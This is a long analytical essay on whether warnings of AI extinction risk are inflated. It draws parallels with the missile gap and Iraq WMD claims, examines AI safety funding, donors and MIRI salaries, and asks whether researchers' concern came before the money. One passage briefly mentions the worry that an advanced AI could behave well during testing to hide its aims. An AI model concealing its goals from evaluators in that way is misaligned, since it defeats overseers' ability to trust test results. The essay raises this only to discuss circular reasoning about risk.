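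Brito and Watkins did accept one piece of evidence, the computer worm Stuxnet. It was discovered in 2010 and had damaged Iranian centrifuges, and anyone with the skill could examine its code. They thought it proved that such weapons were possible, but not that an attack on the power grid was likely.

*Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either*, a reply from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, conceded that many contractors had taken up the subject for the money. But it argued that researchers had discussed the problem long before contractors did, and that networks probed thousands of times a day probably face a real threat. Later events gave both sides some support. Hackers cut off electricity to part of Ukraine in December 2015, but the power was back within hours.

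Thierer, also at Mercatus, widened the idea further in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (2013). He used "technopanic" for an intense public, political and academic reaction to a new technology, and called threat inflation the rhetorical device most crucial to it. He broke such arguments into a frightening situation, a claim that it will come about unless people act, and a conclusion about what to do. A reader can then check whether there is evidence for the danger, whether it has other causes, and whether a milder remedy would work. This is a good way to examine a warning about AI, but sound warnings have the same structure, including fear appeals such as "Smoking causes cancer, so if you smoke you may get it, so don't."

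Thierer later applied the term to AI. In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) called 2023 and early 2024 "banner years" for AI technopanics and documented what they considered the most extreme rhetoric. The term assumes that the concern is excessive, which is the point in dispute. Others have used the idea without the term. Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, has compared talk of imminent AI to the missile gap. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* accuses AI companies of constantly claiming that AGI is months or weeks away as part of their pitch to investors.

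### How well the AI safety field fits

Few of Kaufmann's conditions fit the AI case neatly. The closest match is the change of question. Lennard complained that warnings of extinction cut across older arguments about AI and jobs, bias or privacy. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter published by DeepLearning.AI, makes a related complaint. It expresses respect for people who sincerely fear extinction, but objects to organisations that survey the public to find messages that will turn it against AI. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, came close to admitting a similar choice of message about Iraq when he said that officials had settled on weapons as the one reason everyone could agree on. Still, every new danger changes the question when people first notice it.

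The order of events also differs. Kaufmann found that Bush's officials already wanted to remove Saddam in early 2001 and launched their public campaign in 2002. When Yudkowsky changed direction in 2001, the fear came before the policy, though that is only one man's history.

Control of information fits AI companies far better than it fits the safety field. The companies hold the unreleased systems and internal test results, and they decide how much outsiders see. Safety nonprofits mostly work from public arguments or from access that the companies grant them. Employees who speak out are an exception. When Hubinger gives a probability of extinction, listeners can't tell how much of it rests on information that only Anthropic's staff have seen, and they may trust it more for that reason. If companies exaggerate how near AGI is, as the AI Now Institute believes, the safety field could also adopt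 their inflated timelines without having its own motive to exaggerate.

Outsiders can check some of the evidence. What today's AI systems can do is comparatively well established, like the range of a Soviet missile, because several groups can run the same tests. The step from those abilities to human extinction is more like the number of Soviet launch sites, except that no satellite photograph can settle it. By the standard that Brito and Watkins applied to Stuxnet, published demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would show that a harm is possible, but not how likely it is.

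*From the "Red Juggernaut" to Iraqi WMD* (Cavanaugh 2007) examines the early estimates of the Soviet threat, the escalation in Vietnam and the Iraq war, three American cases in which an administration made the argument. AI safety advocates are in a very different position because they hold no state authority. They have to persuade governments that can ignore them, and they can't classify a dissent or order an analyst to redo an assessment. The comparison is closer inside the field, where a few funders and well-known thinkers have an authority that nobody in the movement has over the general public. Kaufmann's model may therefore explain more about how the field convinces itself than about how it convinces a country.

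The opposing side is also better off than the people who doubted the case for the Iraq war in 2002. AI companies and their investors have far more money than the nonprofits and spend some of it lobbying against regulation. Journalists and scientists who doubt the warnings get plenty of press coverage, as they did in autumn 2026. But a lobbyist can defeat a bill by talking about its cost, without examining any p(doom) estimate. Because so few sceptics of extinction risk are organised, the estimates may be challenged less than the policies based on them.

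The panic that followed Coxon's resignation in September 2026 began with a warning rather than an attack, and the warning itself caused much of the fear. That makes it a poor parallel for 2001, when Americans had seen a real attack and officials turned the fear towards a country that had not carried it out.

Kaufmann's four signs may be more useful than his conditions, because anyone can look for them in a particular argument. A p(doom) should arouse suspicion, for example, if its author takes the gloomiest plausible figure at every step. Circular reasoning is another hazard. Some researchers worry that an advanced AI system could behave well during testing to hide its aims, and it is reasonable to conclude that good behaviour offers little reassurance. But it would be circular to count good behaviour as evidence of hidden aims while also counting bad behaviour as evidence of danger, because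 no test result could then lower the estimate.

### A literature of false alarms

Scholars usually identify threat inflation by looking back at alarms that proved wrong. These cases can show how intelligent people come to accept a mistaken estimate, whether because the question is new, the information is private, they defer to others or nobody argues against it. The missile gap shows that this can happen without anyone lying. How often alarms are inflated remains unknown, because nobody has collected the alarms that proved right for comparison. Kaufmann warned that a single case could not establish whether Iraq was an exception or part of a pattern, and he called for studies that included failed attempts at inflation.

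People can also exaggerate real dangers. *War in Iraq* (Freedman, 2004) describes a long tradition of leaders overstating threats when preparing the public for sacrifice, and some of those leaders faced serious enemies. *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics* (Rosenberg, 2025) uses climate change as one of two examples of persuasion by fear. An advocate who believes that AI could kill everyone might inflate the odds to get people to act, without any financial motive.

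A person's motive for warning of a threat is weak evidence about whether the warning is correct. Richard Clarke, a White House counter-terrorism official, warned the Clinton and Bush administrations about al-Qaeda before September 2001, and he was right. By his own account, Wolfowitz told him that he was giving Osama bin Laden too much credit. Meanwhile, Kaufmann reports, Wolfowitz kept pressing analysts to endorse a theory that Saddam was behind the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, which the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency had studied and rejected.

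Nine years after the attacks, Clarke co-wrote *Cyber War*, which repeated the story of the hacked Brazilian power grid and was among the books Brito and Watkins criticised most severely. A New York Times reviewer set aside doubts about its doomsday scenarios partly because Clarke had been right about al-Qaeda. Clarke had a professional stake in the danger both times, so knowing about that stake would not have helped a listener decide which warning to believe.

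## What the financial records show: donors, budgets and pay

Financial stakes in the AI safety field are easier to look up than Richard Clarke's were, because American charities must publish yearly accounts and several of the field's donors publish lists of their grants. Readers can use these records to work out how much the field depends on a few people and what some of its best-known members earn. The accounts don't record beliefs, so they can't show that money influenced anyone's estimate of the risk.

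### One donor gives most of the money

Manifund, a platform that passes donations to AI safety projects, covers thirteen funders in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). According to the 1 November 2026 edition, they gave about $566 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. Both totals are rough, because many of the entries are best guesses and money that one funder passes to another may be counted twice.

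| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million |

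Coefficient's share of the total is about 72% for 2025 and is expected to fall to about 54% for 2026. The fall depends partly on the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. The foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but by November it had not published a list of them.

Coefficient Giving's own figures differ slightly. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI safety grantmaking put its commitments to technical safety, security and building up the field at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion likely in 2026. Using $351 million for 2025 lowers Coefficient's share that year only to about 69%. Manifund found that Coefficient's public database omits the funder's largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new alignment organisation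 called Resolution.

Gary Marcus's guess that "doomers" had raised close to a billion dollars looks low if he meant the whole field, since Coefficient's three yearly figures alone add up to more than $1.5 billion. But much of that money goes to people whose job is not to warn about AI. One of the larger recent grants, $68 million over three years, went to Epoch AI, which publishes data on how fast AI is improving.

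Most of the $7 billion that Coefficient has given to all causes came from the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, according to Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Other donors are becoming more important. They contributed over $200 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*, and Manifund puts the total for that year at more than $1 billion.

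A nonprofit seeking a second source of funding may find that Moskovitz contributes to that one too. The Survival and Flourishing Fund was for years the grantmaking vehicle of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In its main 2026 round, Tallinn is funding $34.1 million of the recommended grants and Moskovitz $29.0 million. Moskovitz is also among the first funders of Lightcone Commons, a new grant programme expected to give about $45 million in its first round.

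Grantmaking decisions are also concentrated. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient told applicants for grantmaking jobs that a new recruit would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. A researcher could reasonably worry about a single grantmaker's opinion.

The records show that much of the field depends on Moskovitz and Tuna. If they lost interest in AI, or lost their fortune, it would have to shrink or find new backers, as some of it did after the crypto exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. Nobody can tell from the totals whether the donors prefer high estimates of AI risk.

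Coefficient's head of AI safety grantmaking gave shorter timelines as a main reason for spending more, citing fast progress in AI and the revenue of AI companies. Because this belief preceded the increase in spending, the growth in funding isn't evidence that money raises estimates.

An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) observed that AI's growing prominence had not yet brought in much money from newly convinced donors, and that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had been involved for a long time. If frightening statements were an efficient way to raise funds, one might expect more new donors by now, although large donors often take years to commit.

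### Tallinn, governments and the people who build AI

Tallinn's fund organised $33 million of giving in 2023, $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025. About 86% of the 2025 money went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). Tallinn also has a financial interest in AI development, as an early investor in Anthropic.

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, is smaller. It took in $21.3 million in 2024 and spent $17.4 million, according to ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* page, which republishes the charity's tax data. It ended the year with about $5 million after debts, enough for less than four months at that rate. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, was in a more comfortable position, taking in $13.6 million and spending $8.2 million that year, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation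 And Threat Research* page.

Some groups draw on several of these sources. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, announced commitments of more than $30 million for 2025 in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). The main supporters it named included Coefficient, Tallinn's fund, Schmidt Sciences (the foundation of the former Google chief Eric Schmidt) and a fund backed by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. A researcher at FAR.AI has less reason to fear a single donor than one whose whole budget comes from Coefficient.

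Governments offer an alternative to philanthropic funding, though they often share the cost with other funders. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs a research fund of over £27 million with contributions from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several philanthropies. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation are offering university teams about $1.5 million each for a year's work on making AI systems easier to control and understand. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that government institutes have struggled to keep staff.

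Donations from people who work at AI companies could eventually far exceed the sums above, but the large numbers are forecasts. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that share sales by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Berger said that if the owners gave away a tenth each year, their annual donations to all causes would total around $40 billion. He said he had "basically no idea" how much would reach Coefficient.

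Nonprofits hoping for this money have the mixed motives already described, because alarm that hurt the share sales would reduce their donations. Some funders have tried to avoid this problem. Astralis, which supports AI safety work in Europe and Asia, refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. Coefficient announced in October 2026 that any shares it acquires by investing in AI companies will go by default to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that Coefficient has no financial interest in the firms its policy grants might affect.

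### Paying for persuasion

Most of the field's money pays for research, training and organisations. Sponsoring people with audiences is more direct, because the sponsor chooses a message to spread.

The Future of Life Institute has a standing programme for creators who make content about AI safety. In September 2026 it told applicants that it was prioritising harms from advanced systems, loss of control and what it calls the industry's "race-to-replace", according to Manifund. The institute does not publish grant sizes for the programme. Its 2025 grants totalled $7.08 million, including $1 million for HITRECORD, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt's media company.

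Also in September, the physicist and YouTube presenter Sabine Hossenfelder described a paid offer to warn her viewers that AI could cause human extinction. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, has a grant programme for creators too, and groups that favour faster AI development pay creators for the opposite message. One presenter's account isn't enough to establish how common such offers are, or how many people who accept them already held the view they were paid to express.

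Sponsored videos are mainly evidence about whether funding amplifies views. To test whether sponsorship also changes the presenters' views, viewers would have to compare what the presenters said about AI before and after the first payment, so they would need to know when that payment arrived.

For comparison, the AI industry spends large sums on politics. Leading the Future, a network of American political committees that opposes state-by-state AI regulation, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers include Marc Andreessen's investment firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta reported about $24 million of federal lobbying for 2024, on AI and much else, which was more than the Future of Life Institute's total spending that year. OpenAI reported less than $2 million. Companies and campaigners are sometimes on the same side, since Anthropic gave $20 million in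 February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports regulating AI.

Philanthropic grants to AI safety are larger than any of these sums, but they pay for different things. Ordinary American charities may not campaign for candidates, and the law limits how much they can lobby. A billion dollars for alignment research therefore has less influence on an election than a hundred million dollars of campaign spending, and a politician who wants campaign money has at least as much reason to play down the danger of AI as to play it up.

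### How many people hold safety jobs

No official body counts the people working in AI safety. A forum user estimated that the field had about 400 full-time staff in 2022, and a second estimate in September 2025 put the number at about 1,100, which is growth of about 40% a year. Of the 1,100, roughly 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, advocacy and similar tasks.

The later count covers organisations known for AI safety, and readers soon found both undercounts and overcounts. A member of a Berkeley research centre said that it had about 18 technical safety researchers, but the count listed ten. A reader at a Cambridge centre thought that only about a quarter of its 25 listed staff worked on the risks in question. One organisation appears twice with different numbers. The count also leaves out academics who study the same problems under another name, so 1,100 is better read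 as an estimate of the staff at safety organisations than of everyone working on safety.

Some of the people counted do not depend on philanthropists. The count includes about 75 people at the UK AI Security Institute, 50 at the European Union's AI Office, and about 90 technical researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Comparing their estimates with those of nonprofit staff would be useful.

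Funding has grown faster than staff. Coefficient Giving doubled its commitments between 2024 and 2025 and may nearly triple them in 2026, and it considers its own staff time the main limit on its work. Experienced people are therefore scarce, so a good researcher who upset one employer could probably find another.

Newcomers are in a weaker position. By one estimate, between 2,000 and 2,500 people will complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026, about twice the number of staff counted in 2025. Many of the fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. If job insecurity pushes risk estimates upward, the effect should be strongest among recent fellows competing for a first permanent post, because they have published the least and have the most to gain from agreeing with whoever is hiring.

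### What MIRI pays

During the argument about Mechanize, a forum user claimed that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) pays Eliezer Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Nate Soares $235,000. The user predicted that the money would stop coming if the two men announced that the risk of extinction was extremely low.

MIRI paid Yudkowsky $599,970 and Soares $236,614 in 2024, according to its *Form 990* (2025), the annual return that American charities file with the tax authorities. Each also received between $10,000 and $13,000 in other compensation. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* gives the same figures, along with those for earlier years.

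| Year | Yudkowsky's pay | Soares's pay | Donations to MIRI | MIRI's spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $125,000 | $93,333 | $5.5 million | $3.7 million |
| 2021 | $166,490 | $129,916 | $25.8 million | $6.8 million |
| 2022 | $188,233 | $166,575 | $1.6 million | $5.3 million |
| 2023 | $573,477 | $206,615 | $1.2 million | $6.9 million |
| 2024 | $599,970 | $236,614 | $0.6 million | $6.5 million |

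Yudkowsky's pay tripled between 2022 and 2023. He had already been warning about AI for two decades on a fraction of that salary, so the rise can't explain why he adopted the view, though it could give him a financial reason to keep it. By his account, the cryptocurrency gift meant to protect his independence did not come through MIRI, so it does not appear in these figures.

The prediction that donors would leave is harder to check, because donors were already giving less. Donations fell every year after 2021, while MIRI's leaders were making some of the most alarming statements in the field. In 2024 MIRI received about $600,000, less than Yudkowsky's pay and benefits that year. It was relying on its savings, which fell from $29.6 million at the end of 2021 to $15.2 million at the end of 2024.

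MIRI seems to have hardly asked for money in 2024. Its return for that year lists only $22,430 of its $6.5 million spending as fundraising. The fall in donations therefore doesn't show that donors dislike alarm. The low figure also makes it less likely that MIRI sounds the alarm in order to collect money. MIRI had three years of savings, so Yudkowsky and Soares did not need to please donors in 2024 to keep their salaries, though they would at some point.

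MIRI has often paid highly for technical skill, and the filings also include well-paid people who were not warning the public. In 2021 MIRI paid a programmer, Edward Kmett, $599,902, more than three times what it paid Yudkowsky. Its second-highest salary in 2024, $296,735, went to the mathematician Scott Garrabrant.

One participant in the forum argument thought Yudkowsky had been unwise to accept $600,000. This person argued that even if the incentive was weak, critics would cite the number widely and he would lose credibility with people who might otherwise support AI safety.

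### What they could earn elsewhere

The same salary can look modest or very high depending on the comparison. A defender of MIRI noted that OpenAI had advertised $310,000 to $460,000 for a researcher on the team that prepares for dangerous capabilities, and guessed that shares would add another $500,000. Soares's pay was low by comparison. The defender had earned nearly as much as Soares during a MIRI internship that the defender called unproductive.

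Nonprofits can come close to the companies on salary alone. METR had advertised up to $450,000 for senior researchers and engineers, according to the same person. The corporation that runs Tallinn's grant rounds was offering software engineers $250,000 to $350,000 in 2026. Most of the remaining difference comes from company shares, which can be worth more than the salary. Coefficient Giving is encouraging its grantees to budget for higher pay so that they can compete for talent.

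Another participant objected to comparing safety salaries with those at AI companies. Very few research jobs pay as well as AI companies do, and people in ordinary academic or charitable work earn far less. For a philosopher or a policy graduate, a safety job may be the best-paid one available. The comparison with AI companies is also sound, but it applies to different people.

Whether pay gives someone a reason to exaggerate AI risk depends on the difference between their current pay and the best they could get elsewhere if they changed their mind. For example, an engineer earning $400,000 at a safety nonprofit who could get $450,000 and shares at an AI company would be better off financially after deciding that the risk was small. An advocate earning $150,000 whose next-best job pays $90,000 would lose $60,000 a year, and so depends more on their current job despite earning less than the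 engineer. Tax filings show current pay but not what a person could earn elsewhere.

The strongest part of the case against MIRI in the forum argument was a comparison with the founders of Mechanize. The critic argued that machine learning engineers can move between making AI more capable and making it safer, so Mechanize's founders could work on safety if they changed their minds. Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, had spent years on work that the critic thought hardly anyone else would pay for.

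The point is weaker for Soares, who was a software engineer at Microsoft and Google before he joined MIRI. Yudkowsky's case is harder to judge. Defenders thought he could easily earn his present pay as a writer, and the Mechanize founder, who had no reason to flatter him, guessed that he could make $600,000 a year in work unrelated to AI risk. Nobody can check these estimates, because he never sought such offers. His reputation was also built on one thesis, and readers might pay much less for his writing if he abandoned it, or perhaps much more for a while.

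An organisation can also depend on a donor even when few of its staff do. Coefficient recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. Redwood would be in serious trouble without that money, but its engineers could quickly find other work. Its managers and administrators might take longer, and they have some say over what Redwood publishes.

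## Whether the concern came before the money

Concern about AI is older than grants on the scale of Redwood's. People who were worried before anyone would pay them for it can't have adopted the concern for the money. Comparing dated records of warnings and budgets can therefore test part of the charge that the concern is inflated.

### Warnings before there were budgets

In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing told an audience in Manchester that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), wrote in the journal Science that if people can't interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really want. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to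 design better machines than people can would be the last invention humanity need ever make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to control it.

All three earned their living from other work. Good's case is especially useful because he changed his mind. His 1965 paper opened with the claim that human survival depended on building such a machine early, but in a 1998 note he suspected that "survival" should read "extinction". He had no salary or audience that depended on the change. The three men's warnings show that the fear can arise without a reward, but none of the men gave a probability, so the warnings don't show that a p(doom) of 10% is reasonable.

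Yudkowsky and two entrepreneurs, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the field's first organisation, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now MIRI), in 2000 to build advanced AI. After Yudkowsky decided in 2001 that alignment might be a problem, the institute gradually turned from building AI to warning about it. It ran on well under a million dollars a year for most of its first decade.

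In a 2002 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed a badly programmed superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) among the ways humanity could end, and wrote that it would be misguided to put the total risk from all such causes below 25%. Three years later he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which studied those risks, and from then on he had a professional stake in them. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a wide readership.

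Large donations followed within months. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and safety advocates, and Elon Musk then pledged $10 million for research.

| Year | Main grants on record |
|---|---|
| 2015 | Musk's $10 million pledge to the Future of Life Institute; about $1.2 million from Open Philanthropy to the same programme, whose first round shared about $7 million among 37 projects |
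| 2016 | Open Philanthropy gives about $5.6 million to a new centre for AI safety at the University of California, Berkeley, and $500,000 to MIRI |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy gives $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, and $3.75 million over three years to MIRI |

The 2017 grants averaged about $11 million a year over three years. The funders Manifund tracks expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026.

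Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, also changed his mind. In 2012 he published a long critique of the Singularity Institute and declined to recommend donations to it. In 2016 he announced that he now took the risks of advanced AI much more seriously. Pay is an unlikely explanation, because he had money to give and no need to attract any. But he had spent much of the time in between talking to people who were already worried, so he may have been responding to their arguments, their social influence, or both.

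### Alexander's argument from dates

Scott Alexander uses this kind of evidence in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, his October 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, to answer people who think AI companies invented the danger for commercial gain. His reply depends on when the companies' leaders first spoke about the danger.

Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, discussed AI safety strategy with Yudkowsky and others on 27 October 2013. He did not work in the technology industry at the time. Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014. In February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

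There is strong evidence that Amodei's concern came before the money. In July 2017, when he was an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, a worry he still expressed in 2026. Alexander also repeats a New Yorker story about Page Hedley, whom Amodei had hired to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley presented a plan to avoid such a race, and he remembers that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how to raise more money. This is one participant's memory, but it suggests that in 2017 raising the alarm did not yet please people at OpenAI who were thinking about revenue.

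The other two cases need qualifying. Musk had already invested in two AI companies, DeepMind and Vicarious, when he gave his first warnings, although Alexander writes that he had no business ventures in AI at the time. Musk said in June 2014 that he had invested to keep an eye on the technology, not for the return. Altman's February 2015 warning called for regulation that would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", a rule that would favor anyone who expected to be counted among the good guys. By May he was suggesting to Musk that if nobody could stop AI, someone other than Google should build it first. He may well have been sincere in both months, but the warning and the business plan were about three months apart, not ten.

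Alexander's second piece of evidence is that experts without a company are worried too. He cites a survey of mostly academic AI researchers and the example of Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. Bengio was not working for a major AI company when he began campaigning in 2023. Alexander adds that LeCun, the only one of the three who is not worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. But LeCun was dismissing the danger years before he founded that company, so the test of dates favours him as much as it does Amodei.

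### Whom the dates clear

The early record is good evidence that money did not create the beliefs of Yudkowsky, Bostrom or Amodei. It is weaker evidence about what happened to those beliefs once their careers depended on them. To judge that, a reader would need to know whether each person's estimate of the risk rose as his career grew, and few people in the 2000s recorded such estimates.

The dates also don't cover most people in the field. When Amodei spoke to 80,000 Hours in 2017, OpenAI's safety team had two members, him and Paul Christiano, and a third was due in a few weeks. If the two forum counts of the field's staff are right, at least 700 of the people working in it in 2025 joined after 2022, when fellowships, salaries and grants were already available. Their motives for joining could be completely different from the founders'.

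People can also gain status from a belief before they gain money from it. Yudkowsky had a devoted readership long before he had a large salary, and Bostrom led an institute at Oxford. Amodei, then a young scientist, joined Yudkowsky and Karnofsky in the 2013 strategy discussion. In 2017 Amodei and Christiano, who made up OpenAI's safety team, were also Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. Nobody could have counted on that in 2013, but people who wanted this circle's respect had reasons to take its central concern seriously.

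It is less clear whether the circle gave more respect to people with more alarming estimates. Christiano has long been among its most admired thinkers, although he is much less pessimistic than Yudkowsky. Robin Hanson, an economist who argued against Yudkowsky's predictions in a long public debate in 2008, kept the respect of many of the same readers. These examples suggest that the early community rewarded people for engaging with the question, across a fairly wide range of answers. A milder pressure toward alarm is still possible, since people who thought the whole subject was silly would not have stayed long enough to earn respect.

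### What three people gave up

Defenders of the field also make an argument that does not depend on dates. Some people have given up pay, shares or careers to warn about AI, a loss economists call an opportunity cost, and people rarely give up a fortune to spread a claim they think is false. Three cases come up often, and the sums need checking.

Daniel Kokotajlo's case is the best documented. OpenAI's exit papers in 2024 forbade departing staff ever to criticise the company or to mention that they had signed such a promise. Anyone who refused could lose all the equity they had already earned, according to the journalist Kelsey Piper. Kokotajlo refused. He told the New York Times that his shares were worth roughly $1.7 million, while TIME put the figure at about $2 million. He estimated the loss at 85% or more of his family's net worth.

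Kokotajlo did not lose his equity in the end. After Piper's reporting in May 2024, Altman apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so from people who refused to sign. Retellings have often left this out. When Luisa Rodriguez interviewed Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025, she said in her introduction that his refusal had meant giving up millions of dollars in equity.

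The shares have probably become far more valuable since. Investors valued OpenAI at about $80 billion in early 2024 and at $852 billion in the later funding round that The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires* describes. If Kokotajlo's holding had grown in proportion, $1.7 million would have become about $18 million (1.7 × 852/80). The true figure would be lower, because issuing new shares dilutes the old ones. He may also have sold some; former employees could take part in a $6.6 billion share sale in October 2025.

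This doesn't weaken the evidence that he was sincere, because he expected to lose the money when he refused to sign. But if he still holds the shares, he now gains financially when OpenAI does well, which gives him no reason to exaggerate the danger of its products. Giving up the job was probably the larger and more certain loss. OpenAI's stock awards later averaged roughly $1.5 million per worker, according to Jacobs in *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO*.

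Jacob Coxon gave up less, or at least something less definite, than many accounts imply. He resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, and staff there must stay for six before any shares vest, as Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an interview for Axios. Alexander says he was "likely giving up millions", which is plausible for a researcher in his position, but Coxon has not published a figure.

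He also kept his shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that when a Stanford professor asked him on stage why he hadn't given them up, he replied, "I like money, bro. I agree, it's blood money". He said he would donate the proceeds if he thought it would change anything, and he has not disclosed what the shares are worth. He told the same audience that he wasn't sure he had been right to leave, since he might have had more effect by staying to do safety research. He also said he might go back to an AI company. These admissions make it hard to accuse him of posing as a martyr.

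Hinton left Google in May 2023, when he was 75. He gave his age as one reason, and he also wanted to speak about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on his employer. How much money he gave up by leaving is not public, but Google had bought his start-up for a reported $44 million ten years earlier, so he had probably already made most of his money from the company. Prospect quotes his warning on British television in September 2026, in which he called Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% "not unreasonable". Alexander gives Hinton's own figure as between 10% and 50%.

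Of the three, Hinton had the least need of money or standing. He had already won the Turing Award and spent decades developing the technology he now warned about. He said he had once thought that AI more intelligent than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but recent systems convinced him that it was closer. A wealthy man of retirement age gives up little by retiring, so his case is better evidence that he changed his mind without gaining anything he lacked than that he made a sacrifice.

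All three worked at an AI company when they decided to leave. Coxon trained models, and Kokotajlo, who already had short timelines when he joined, worked on governance at a company that sells them. Their pay gave them reasons to worry less, but they became or stayed alarmed anyway. This is evidence against the idea that people stay alarmed only where safety funding supports it. People at nonprofits, whose salaries do depend on the danger, may still give higher estimates of it than they otherwise would.

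### Sacrifice that brings attention

Giving up money can bring other rewards, including public attention. Prospect noted with some surprise that Coxon was a 27-year-old junior researcher, and his resignation post had over 115 million views by the next day. Mills made the lost equity the headline of the interview. About five months after Kokotajlo left OpenAI, TIME named him one of the hundred most influential people in AI for 2024, and its profile led with his refusal to sign. He then founded a nonprofit, whose scenario *AI 2027* drew about a million visitors in its first few weeks, according to Rodriguez.

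This does not mean that either man made his sacrifice to get attention. Kokotajlo wrote soon after leaving that he was a bit scared of the media and did not know whether the sacrifice had been worth it. He also accepted what looked like a certain loss when he could not count on becoming famous. Still, after a few such departures have drawn attention, the next person to leave can reasonably expect some, so later resignations are weaker evidence than the early ones.

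Quiet departures are more informative on this question. William Saunders, who worked on OpenAI's team for controlling highly advanced AI, resigned in February 2024 and at first answered "no comment" when asked why. According to thezvi, Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google in autumn 2026 because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, and he thought AI was already progressing too fast. He announced his resignation publicly but did not claim secret knowledge about extinction.

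Some people warn without leaving their jobs. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon and said Anthropic had no plan yet for the problem, but kept his job there. He took some risk by criticising his employer, though less than Coxon did. If listeners believe only those who resign, they will hear from the people most willing to make a dramatic gesture, who may also have the highest estimates of the danger.

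### The people nobody counts

Stories of sacrifice usually leave out how many people were in a position to make one. Kokotajlo gave one of the few available figures when he told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that OpenAI had once had about 30 people working on the long-term safety of very powerful AI and that about 16 remained. So around 14 left within months, and only a few of them gave a public warning. Some of the best-known people who left, such as Jan Leike, who had co-led Saunders's team, went to Anthropic, where they could expect similar pay and shares.

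We can learn little from the 16 who stayed, who may have felt reassured, feared losing money, or believed their work was more useful inside. Counting them all as unworried would be as unfair as counting all 14 who left as alarmed.

A more serious omission concerns people who become less worried. Imagine that ten safety researchers decide the danger is worse than they thought, leave well-paid company jobs and give interviews about it, while ten others decide it is smaller and leave their nonprofits for company jobs at twice the salary. The public hears ten warnings from people who gave up money and no reassurance from anyone who did, although equal numbers changed their minds in each direction. Anyone who notices the second group may assume they changed their minds for the money. People rarely lose money by offering reassurance, because most employers who want it pay well.

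The nearest equivalent would be a safety researcher who publicly lowered their estimate and lost a grant, a job or friends as a result. Someone looking for balance should search for such researchers as hard as the field's defenders have searched for people like Kokotajlo.

### Testing the people who joined later

A researcher could extend the test to later entrants by comparing what they thought before their first safety job with what they thought afterwards. Many left dated records of their views on forums, social media, blogs and forecasting sites, so the researcher could collect every estimate a person made from several years before that job to several years after it. The estimates would have to share a definition and a deadline, or differences in wording would look like changes in belief.

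Kokotajlo published a detailed forecast of rapid AI progress in 2021, the year before he joined OpenAI, so he didn't get his short timelines from working there. But he was already working for a safety nonprofit when he wrote it, so a proper test of whether his concern came before the money would have to start earlier.

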